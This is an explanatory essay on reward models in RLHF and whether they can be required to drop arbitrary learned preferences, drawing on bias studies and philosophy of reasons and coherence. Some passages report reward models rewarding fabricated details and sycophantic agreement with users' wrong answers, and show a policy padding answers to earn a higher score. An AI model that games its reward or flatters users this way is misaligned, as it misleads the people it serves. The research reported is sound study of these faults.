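# Can a learned reward function be required to give up odd human preferences?

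## What a learned reward function is, and what could require it to change

A learned reward function, or reward model, is a model that developers train on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks that nobody can specify in advance. For example, no one has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and the method remains a standard stage in building language models.

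People bring their quirks to the judgements used to train a reward model, so the model can learn to reward features that look arbitrary. Some quirks are mistakes that people would disown if someone pointed them out. Others are idiosyncratic preferences in the strict sense that the person wants something for its own sake, few others want it, and there is no further reason for wanting it. Such a preference may also be reflectively stable, meaning that its holder would keep it after learning the relevant facts and resolving every inconsistency. Whether anything could require a reward model to give up a preference like that depends on what kind of thing a reward model is and on who is subject to the requirement.

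### From human choices to scores

Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The standard way of turning these picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose that each answer has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that a rater prefers A to B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)). The result is

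P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

The scores come from a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To train it, developers take the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater picked in each recorded choice, and adjust the model to raise the average logarithm of these probabilities. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this in effect moves the predicted win rates until they match the human ones.

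Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to the score of any answer whose list has an odd number of items. Two answers on removing a wine stain are equally accurate and clear, but one has five steps and the other has four. The five-step answer scores 0.8 higher, so the formula predicts that it will win about 69% of the time.

The gap can also be calculated from raters' choices. If they choose the odd list in a share q of such pairs, the best-fitting gap is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.8 for q = 0.69. The fitting procedure adds the bonus because it improves the fit, even if nobody intended it.

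A 69% win rate for odd lists could arise because every rater leans mildly towards them, or because 38% of raters always pick the odd list and the rest pick either list with equal probability. The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish these cases, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions that are often violated in practice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the approach to the view that people are noisy maximisers of a reward. On that view, the 31% of choices that went to even lists are noise, but they may reflect the tastes of other raters.

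In the setup Lambert describes, the policy generates a complete answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy near its starting point, the algorithm maximises the expected score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones.

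*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, which is to multiply the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of an odd list over an equally good even one by exp(0.8/β). If the two were equally likely to begin with, then with β = 1 the odd list appears 69% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 2,980, and even lists almost never appear. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the policy.

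### Raters, reward model and policy

The odd preference can be present in the raters, the reward model or the policy without being present in the other two. Only the raters have a preference in the everyday sense. In the reward model, it is a pattern in the scores, and in the policy, it is a tendency in the text the policy produces.

A reward model might give a bonus to odd-numbered lists even if the raters don't care about the number of items. Perhaps the best writers in the dataset happened to favour five-item lists, and the fit attributed the effect of good writing to the number. A policy trained with this bonus might show hardly any trace of it because the KL penalty β was high. A policy could also write odd-numbered lists without any bonus, because they were common in its pretraining text. Even when the reward model accurately reflects the raters' overall preference, its ranking doesn't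 show how much they disagree. The raters split 69 to 31 in favour of the odd-numbered list, but the model scores that list higher in every matched pair.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this sort of gap in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In 2,500 comparisons from the data behind four open reward models, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. By the formula above, that corresponds to a score gap of 0.64, not far from the invented 0.8. The researchers then rewrote answers so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one feature, and had both reward models and people judge the pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vague answers and on jargon-heavy ones. Averaged over five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12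 with human choices. The models were rewarding features that people, on balance, slightly disliked, though the exact figures deserve some caution because people judged only 100 pairs per feature.

### Reasons, motives and rationality

Whether anyone is required to give up a preference is a question about reasons, which can be normative or motivating. A normative reason counts in favour of an act or attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the one on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour and may also be why she acts. A corrupt minister might impose the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, a motive that does nothing to justify it. Similarly, one could explain completely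 why a rater clicks on five-item lists and still not know whether there is a normative reason for or against doing so.

A reason is also weaker than a requirement. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there are reasons both to tell it and not to, and what one ought to do depends on which are stronger. A rater whose colleagues tease her about her taste for odd lists might have some reason to drop it without being required to.

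In *Rationality and Reasons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit also distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to do, which depends on our beliefs. In his example, a hotel guest wrongly believes the building is on fire. It may then be rational for the guest to jump into the canal, though no fact counts in favour of jumping. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know that it would, you have most reason to take it, even though taking it would be irrational.

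Suppose a rater wrongly believes that editors proofread only the lists with an odd number of items. Given that belief, it is rational for her to choose odd lists, though she has no reason to. If she learns the truth, she should lose the preference, since she wanted odd lists only as a sign of accuracy. Another rater knows all the facts and simply likes five items better than four. There is no false belief to correct, and Parfit holds that for people who know the relevant facts, what it is rational to prefer is the same as what they have reason to prefer. Whether this rater should give up the preference then depends on whether the facts supply any reason against the liking itself. Desire-based and value-based theories disagree about this, because the former derive reasons from what a person wants or would want after informed deliberation, and the latter derive them from what is worth wanting.

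Parfit also separates object-given reasons, which come from the thing wanted, from state-given reasons, which come from having the desire. A rater who prefers recipes with a fifth step might have an object-given reason to give up that preference if the fifth step adds nothing to the recipe, and a state-given reason if having the preference is getting the rater dropped from the project.

### What a system needs before it can have reasons

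Normative reasons are what a person should take into account when deliberating. A standard reward model does not deliberate. It takes in text and outputs a number, and no step in between weighs the oddness of a list against anything else or checks whether the bonus is warranted. There may be excellent reasons to change the model, but they are not reasons *for the model*. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, the reason to adjust it belongs to whoever wants to know their weight.

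Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how systems learn. An image classifier that learns from correct labels has a function, as a heart does, and can perform it well or badly. Butlin denies that it has goals, because a system with goals must have learned to select outputs for their later effects, and a classifier's outputs during training don't affect which inputs it receives next. Reward models learn the way classifiers do, from a fixed set of labelled comparisons.

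Going by how it was fitted, a reward model's function is to predict what raters choose. If raters do pick odd lists 69% of the time, the model is working properly when it adds the 0.8 bonus, and removing the bonus would make its predictions worse. The bonus is a malfunction only if raters have no such preference.

Some newer reward models produce something that looks like deliberation. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) deals with models that write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning could in principle include an objection to counting list items. But the objection might not affect the verdict. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always cause the action it then selects.

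The policy is a more promising candidate. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. It is less clear whether this covers a policy trained by RLHF. In the earlier paper, Butlin excludes most systems built for "bandit" problems, where outputs do not change the situation, and Lambert notes that RLHF in its usual form, with one prompt and one answer, has this structure. But each word the policy writes becomes input for the next, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies. Policies that learn over long, multi-step tasks fit Butlin's account of agency better.

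A system can act for reasons in pursuit of a goal without being able to question the goal. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes three levels of agency. Intentional agents pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. Reflective agents can also endorse or reject their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agents can also assess whether these states are justified, and adopt principles accordingly. A system seems to need rational agency to have a reason to give up its preference for odd lists, because it must be able to ask whether the preference is justified and change it in light of the answer.

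To tell whether a system reaches the bottom rung, List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent. A reward model does badly on this test, because treating it as an agent adds nothing to the explanation that it returns a score. To tell whether a system acts from a principle or merely in line with it, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar look at whether the behaviour persists when circumstances change. A comparable test for the odd lists would be to tell the policy that its filler steps mislead readers, then check whether it stops adding them and whether it still refrains when adding them would earn a higher score.

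Opinions differ on present systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that today's AI agents lack the capacity to form, revise and pursue ends of their own, in their sense. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough, that current language models arguably show some, and that a system that can respond to a user's reasons could equally respond to its own. That last inference seems poorly supported. A policy can learn to track what users want because doing so earns high scores, which is no evidence that it could reject what the scores reward. At the other extreme, *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) holds that norms cannot govern an optimisation-based system and that people can only evaluate the system against them, though its criteria allow for artificial agents of a different design. This dispute is about policies and the agents built on them, so it doesn't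 support the idea that an ordinary scoring function has reasons.

### Required of whom

"Required to give up" can therefore mean that the system has reason to revise the preference, that the people it learned from have reason to revise theirs, or that the developers have reason to change the system.

On the question about the system, the reward model has no reasons, so it has no reason to revise anything. The question remains open for the policy. Even a policy that could reconsider its aims might not do so if Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The other two questions are about human beings, who plainly can have reasons, and those two questions may have different answers.

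Suppose the rater who knows the facts and just likes five better than four has no reason to change her preference. The developers may still have reason to remove the reward model's bonus for five. For example, a user asks how to reset a router, which takes four steps. The policy can give those four, or add a pointless fifth that makes the answer worse by 0.5 on the reward model's scale. With the bonus of 0.8, the padded answer scores 0.3 higher, so training favours it, and the user, who never shared the rater's preference, has to read a useless step.

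The reverse can be true of the rater who trusts in proofreading. She has every reason to drop her preference, but the developers may have no reason to do anything about it if their product is a voice assistant that never produces lists. If the system is a private assistant trained for one person who loves odd lists and knows their drawbacks, perhaps nobody has reason to change anything.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more general reason to separate the raters' question from the developers'. They argue that developers should align a system with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, finding that raters sincerely prefer odd lists does not settle what the assistant should write. Expected utility theory does not settle it either, since, as they point out, it does not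 specify which preferences are acceptable. The developers' case against the bonus rests on how it affects the answers people receive, so it can be a good case even if there is nothing wrong with liking odd numbers.

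## Finding out where an odd preference came from

Whether a rater has reason to give up a liking for odd-numbered lists only matters if some rater has one, and a reward model's bonus for such lists is weak evidence of that. The raters may like these lists, or they may like something that tends to come with them, such as good writing. Training may have turned a faint or accidental pattern in their choices into a bonus of 0.8. Or the preference may come from the base model, the existing language model that developers turn into a reward model, because some of its habits survive the training.

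It makes sense to check these possibilities in that order because the early checks are cheap. Developers already have the recorded choices, and they can pay people a modest fee to compare new pairs of answers. But to show that a preference came from the base model, they usually have to train more reward models.

### What the recorded choices show

The simplest check is to count how often the odd list won among the recorded pairs in which one list is odd and the other even. If there are hardly any such pairs, the model can't have learned much about odd numbers from the choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. For each of seven datasets, they trained a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features. They used a language model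 to describe each feature in words, and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning when length stayed the same.

Some of the results look like mere taste. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants.

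Other results are misleading if read as tastes. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters were probably choosing the answer that stayed on topic. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices, so a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

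The way pairs are assembled can also make a feature predict the winner. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict the winning answers in RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. Length predicted the winner, with an odds ratio of 2, even in one part of the set that its designers had built to be neutral.

A regression can only control for measured variables. If nobody recorded who wrote which answer, a habit of the best writers will still look like something raters wanted. To find out whether raters wanted an odd number of items, someone has to change the number of items and keep the rest of the answer the same.

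### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this kind of test on five features that language models often overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For the first three, they used 100 real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that state an opinion, and for vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing.

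GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it to add the feature. Rewriting also changes other things, such as making the phrasing smoother, so GPT-4o rewrote the answer a second time to remove the feature. The researchers then compared the two rewrites, instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original. Since both versions had been rewritten, most of the remaining difference between them should be the feature.

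Four reward models scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise. The researchers then calculated skew, which is how often the version with the feature won, and miscalibration, which is how often the model and the human majority disagreed. Both measures are useful because a model and a group of people could each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, but in different pairs.

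The results suggest that the preferences had different origins. The preference for lists seems to reflect something people really do like. Raters clearly favoured lists in the training data, and in the edited pairs the reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

In the training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. When jargon was the main difference, people chose it only 20.9% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon usually comes with expertise, and the raters preferred the expertise. The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, fairly close to the figure in the training data. The paper describes the models as relying too heavily on such features, but for jargon they seem to have learned the raters' choices reasonably well, though those choices are a poor guide to what people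 think of jargon itself.

The preference for length is harder to trace to the raters. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. Length correlated with human choices about as strongly in the training data as in the edited pairs, so the data apparently contained no preference for length that the models could have learned. Vagueness follows a similar pattern. For both features, the training method or the base models are likelier sources of the preference than the raters.

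On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Despite these similar overall rates, the models and people disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. Three general-purpose language models, also tested as judges, chose the agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such models may therefore be training on a preference that the human raters did not have.

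With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, but the gaps on jargon and length are much larger than that. A more serious problem is that the people who judged the edited pairs were not the people whose choices trained the reward models, so some of the difference between 54.4% and 20.9% could come from using different raters. The edits may also have changed more than the intended feature, since replacing plain words with technical ones makes an answer harder to read.

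Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used edited pairs to look for biases that nobody had thought of. One language model proposed features, others edited answers to add or remove them, and the search kept features that raised the reward model's score but made the answer worse according to an AI judge. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, then the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, tended to reward triple spaces between words in answers to political questions. It also scored answers an average of 2.5 points higher when they added invented details about events that never happened, though the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. No people judged these pairs, but it is hard to believe that many raters wanted triple spaces.

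In the same study, putting an answer into a list changed its score by an average of 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. On requests for how-to guides, it added 2.3, which gives a predicted win rate of 91% under the Bradley-Terry formula. A test of odd-numbered lists that used all kinds of prompts could therefore easily miss a bonus that appears only in instructions.

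Because the edits might mislead, other researchers have added safeguards. *RewardExplainer* (2026) counts a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model's scores contradicted a clear human preference and editing the feature in both directions confirms its effect on the score. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead uses 1,000 unedited pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred an answer to one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. Such pairs show whether a model's bias makes its scores contradict people's choices, but they can't isolate the feature responsible.

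### What training adds

A reward model can learn a preference by accident. Suppose the raters don't care whether a list has an odd number of items, and only 20 pairs in the dataset pit an odd-numbered list against an even-numbered one. The raters will still choose the odd-numbered list in at least 14 of those pairs about 6% of the time. If they choose it in exactly 14, the best-fitting bonus is ln(14/6), or 0.85, slightly more than the 0.8 in the example. Answers differ in thousands of small ways, so a fair number of features will show a similar imbalance by chance. A fresh set of choices from the same raters would usually reveal the accident, because the pattern would not repeat.

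A model can also exaggerate a weak but real pattern in its training data. Accuracy is harder for a model to detect than the number of items in a list, so it may use the number as a stand-in for quality it can't recognise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect something similar happens with length, because longer responses in the training data are often more thorough.

They also tried to train the leanings away. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer the rater had rejected. This was meant to teach the reward model to prefer the original winner to a loser that now contained, say, jargon. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and continued training the reward models on this data.

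Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. The 3.4-point fall for length is well within the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the score fell by about 0.9% on average, while the share of pairs in which the models chose the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

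Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These increases are also within the margin of error, but there is good reason to expect them, because the feature appears only in the losing answer of each new pair, so training lowers its score whether or not people like it. That helps when people dislike the feature, but people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so there was nothing to correct. The method works best when its user already knows where the preference came from.

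Overcorrection also occurs in widely used models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. An older model overscored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A penalty for length in such a model may therefore come from an earlier correction rather than from what the raters wanted.

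A crude repair can make a reward function less accurate on other comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a correction that targeted length alone. It raised accuracy on the hard comparisons in one benchmark from 42% to 72%, but lowered accuracy on the easy ones from 87.6% to 46.3%, which is worse than guessing. This was a single run of a method the paper used as a baseline, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the trade-off.

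### What the base model brings

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the base model remains after a reward model has learned from human choices. They had ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, score one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were requests, in various wordings, for the greatest thing ever, and half were for the worst. They sorted the answers with word lists that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, such as "love" and "family".

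The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which makes it unlikely that the models were simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

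The ten models came from several developers who had used different data, so the base model was not the only possible explanation. The researchers therefore looked at the base models directly. They took the exp(r/β) rule, which gives the trained policy for any reward, and ran it backwards. For any two language models, π₁ and π₂, this gives the reward that would have turned the first into the second:

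r₁→₂(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and c(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the answers with the highest implicit reward are the ones training would have to encourage to make Gemma behave like Llama.

In practice, this formula gives too much weight to words that neither model would ever use. Suppose Gemma gives a nonsense word a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a word whose probability rises from 20% to 60%, which would change the model's answers a great deal, it is only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

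½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

After weighting, the nonsense word scores about 0.000003 and the common word 0.44. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top.

They then compared small versions of Gemma and Llama on the prompt about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 possible answers, and "Love" scored lower than all but a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. Developers had already trained these versions to follow instructions, but the researchers found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities of two earlier versions that had only learned to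 predict text. The leaning was therefore present before any rater had compared two answers.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about constant. Because both learned from the same comparisons, the comparisons can't explain the remaining gap.

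More data helped. When the researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000. Qwen, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma did, and it still differed from both after the largest run. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

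One-word answers to grand questions are very different from ordinary use, and nobody has shown that the same gap appears in, say, advice about a job offer. But Fein and colleagues found differences between base models on a more practical task. They tested two reward models of the same size from the same Skywork training pipeline, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. On questions the models could otherwise get right, the Llama-based model favored a user's wrong answer 31% of the time and the Qwen-based model 24% of the time.

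### Testing the odd-numbered lists

To test the bonus for odd lists, developers could split one step of a four-step answer in two, or merge two steps of a five-step answer, changing as few words as possible. They also need six-step versions, because comparing only four steps with five can't distinguish a liking for odd numbers from a liking for more steps. Someone who likes more steps will choose six over five, while someone who likes odd numbers will choose five over both four and six.

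The reward model can score all of these versions in minutes. It is harder to have people judge them, preferably the original raters and mostly as answers to how-to questions. With 100 judgements the margin of error is about ten points, which is enough to tell a 69% preference from indifference but not a 55% one. With 1,500 judgements it is about 2.5 points. Giving each rater many pairs also helps, because repeated choices by the same person can show whether all raters share a mild preference or only some have a strong one.

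If a single source were responsible for the whole bonus, the results would look roughly like this:

| Source of the bonus | People's choices in edited pairs | Recorded choices | Training again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like odd lists | Odd wins about 69% | Odd wins about 69%, even among equally good answers | Bonus remains with new data or another base model |
| Odd lists come with good writing | About 50% | About 69%, but about 50% among equally good answers | Bonus remains until the data separate the two |
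| Training exaggerated an accident | About 50% | A small excess, or few relevant pairs | Bonus shrinks with fresh choices from the same raters |
| Base model already favoured odd lists | About 50% | About 50% | Bonus changes with another base model |

A preference will often have more than one source. Suppose people choose the odd list in 57% of the edited pairs. That corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28, so about a third of the reward model's 0.8 bonus reflects something people like, and the rest needs another explanation. If a second reward model, trained on the same choices but from a different base, has a bonus of only 0.4, then the choice of base model probably accounts for about half of the original 0.8. These estimates are rough because the sources can reinforce each other.

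Developers can also reverse some of the recorded choices so that odd and even lists win equally often, retrain the reward model, and see whether the bonus disappears. Movva and colleagues did something comparable with Chatbot Arena, where people often voted against answers that refused harmful requests. When they reversed the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The recorded votes were therefore responsible for much of the model's leaning against such refusals.

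### How much of it is human

Many of the preferences that reward models seem to inherit from humans may not be held by any human. The best evidence comes from models trained on the same human choices. If two of these models rank love and freedom differently, at least one has a ranking that the choices don't explain. The results on length and jargon also support this, since people mostly rejected these features when they could see them in isolation.

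List formatting, however, looked just as much like a machine's quirk, and people turned out to like it. The researchers mostly chose features they already suspected, or searched for bad ones, so their results don't show what share of a typical reward model's preferences come from people. For Llama and Gemma, at least, enough data removed most of the difference that came from the base models.

A majority vote also can't rule out that some raters have a preference. In Community Alignment, raters strongly favoured bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A few people may enjoy jargon, and one rater in fifty may care a great deal about odd numbers. To find that rater, developers would have to look at each rater's choices, which most of these studies did not do. Even then, a rater who reliably chooses five steps over both four and six might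 do so because of a false belief about lists with an odd number of steps, and edited pairs alone would not reveal that belief.

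## Telling a mistake from a real preference

Even if paired tests that vary only the number of items show that raters prefer odd-numbered lists, the preference could still rest on a mistake. The philosopher David Hume thought that a preference is unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, and that even then the fault is in the judgement. Decision theorists usually add that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls the combined view moderate Humeanism. If this view is right, developers can check a preference for false judgements and inconsistency without deciding whether oddness is worth caring about.

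### False beliefs and forgotten purposes

If a rater chooses odd lists because she thinks editors proofread only those, developers can tell her that this is false and show her similar pairs again. If a group of such raters chose the odd list 69% of the time before the correction and 50% afterwards, the false belief explains the whole preference. If they still choose it 60% of the time, the best-fitting bonus is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so about half of the original 0.8 remains. Developers should give a comparison group an irrelevant fact about lists instead, because raters may change their choices to please whoever is correcting them.

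People also give false reasons for liking things they would like anyway. A rater might say that odd lists are easier to remember, learn that they aren't, and still choose them because her preference never depended on that belief.

People can also mistake a means for an end. For example, an editor might have spent years at a magazine that printed a photo beside the middle item of every list, so each list needed an odd number of items. A chatbot's answer has no photo, but she still picks five steps over four. If she stops caring about the number once someone reminds her about the photos, she was treating a means as an end. But she may have come to like odd-length lists for their own sake, just as plenty of people learned to cook to save money and now enjoy cooking. In that case, how the preference began doesn't make it a mistake.

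A rater's preference for odd numbers can conflict with her other aims. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, describes a person who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, but doesn't intend the means. A rater is in this position if she intends to pick the more useful answer, as her instructions say, and believes that the four-step answer is more useful, but clicks on the five-step one. She can become coherent by clicking on the four-step answer or by giving up on the instructions, and neither requires her to stop liking odd numbers.

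### Preferences that run in a circle

The standard example of inconsistency is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Sensible people can have such preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and takes less sugar whenever the taste is the same, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three to one because she has a sweet tooth.

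The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. In Gustafsson's version, a university in 1955 has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean lets her swap each contract for the one she prefers, at $20 a swap. After three swaps she has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. After ten rounds she has lost $600.

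She could escape by looking ahead. If she held the associate contract, she would pay to return to the full professorship, so making the second swap would leave her with her original contract and $60 poorer. She would rather be an assistant professor and $20 poorer, so she makes the first swap and stops. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes this reply as a common view. Gustafsson accepts that it defeats the standard pump, but argues that other sequences of offers work even on people who look ahead. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, removes the dean from the example. If the candidate has to choose one of the three contracts, she will prefer another to whichever she picks.

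Katja Grace, the main author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), doubts that the threat of such losses would necessarily make an agent change its preferences. The agent would have to notice the cycle, face a serious enough risk of loss, be able to change its preferences, and treat the loss as a reason to do so. It might instead infer that losing the money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good.

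But that inference relies on transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The candidate prefers each contract to the one before, even after paying $20. She can conclude that the whole round left her better off only by assuming that a series of improvements is an improvement overall, and her own preferences violate that assumption. If she accepts the assumption, she has a contradiction to resolve. Otherwise, her only preference about the round as a whole is to have kept her $60.

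This answers only part of Grace's doubt. Wanting to keep $60 gives the candidate a reason to stop trading with the dean, but she can stop without changing her mind about the contracts. Her wish to keep the money is also just another preference, and as Gustafsson notes, freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. The risk of loss may also be small. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms of rational choice. The review found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money.

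Worsnip's explanation of why people tend to drop cyclic preferences doesn't depend on losses. A philosopher might prefer working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article, as long as he compares only two at a time. When he has all three clearly in mind, he will feel pressure to give up one of these preferences. If he doesn't, Worsnip would say that he has competing desires and no overall preference. But Worsnip takes no position on whether people always have reason to be coherent, so his account explains why they drop cyclic preferences without showing that they ought to. It also doesn't predict that a machine will drop them, since on this account a machine that kept cycling while considering all the options together would not have had preferences in the first place.

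A standard reward model can't rank answers in a cycle, because it gives each answer to a prompt a single score. But the majority preferences of its raters can form a cycle, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters were indifferent. So a consistent reward model is not evidence that its raters' choices are consistent.

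### A consistent liking for odd numbers

An arbitrary preference can pass every one of these consistency tests. Let q(x) be the quality of an answer x, and let o(x) be 1 if its list has an odd number of items and 0 otherwise. The utility function of an agent that likes odd lists could be

u(x) = q(x) + 0.8 · o(x)

In the router example, suppose the four-step answer has a quality of 2.0, the padded five-step answer 1.5, and a three-step answer that leaves out a necessary step 0.9. With the bonus, the five-step answer has a utility of 2.3, the four-step answer 2.0, and the three-step answer 1.7. This ranking can't be circular, because the changes in utility around a circle add up to zero, so they can't all be gains.

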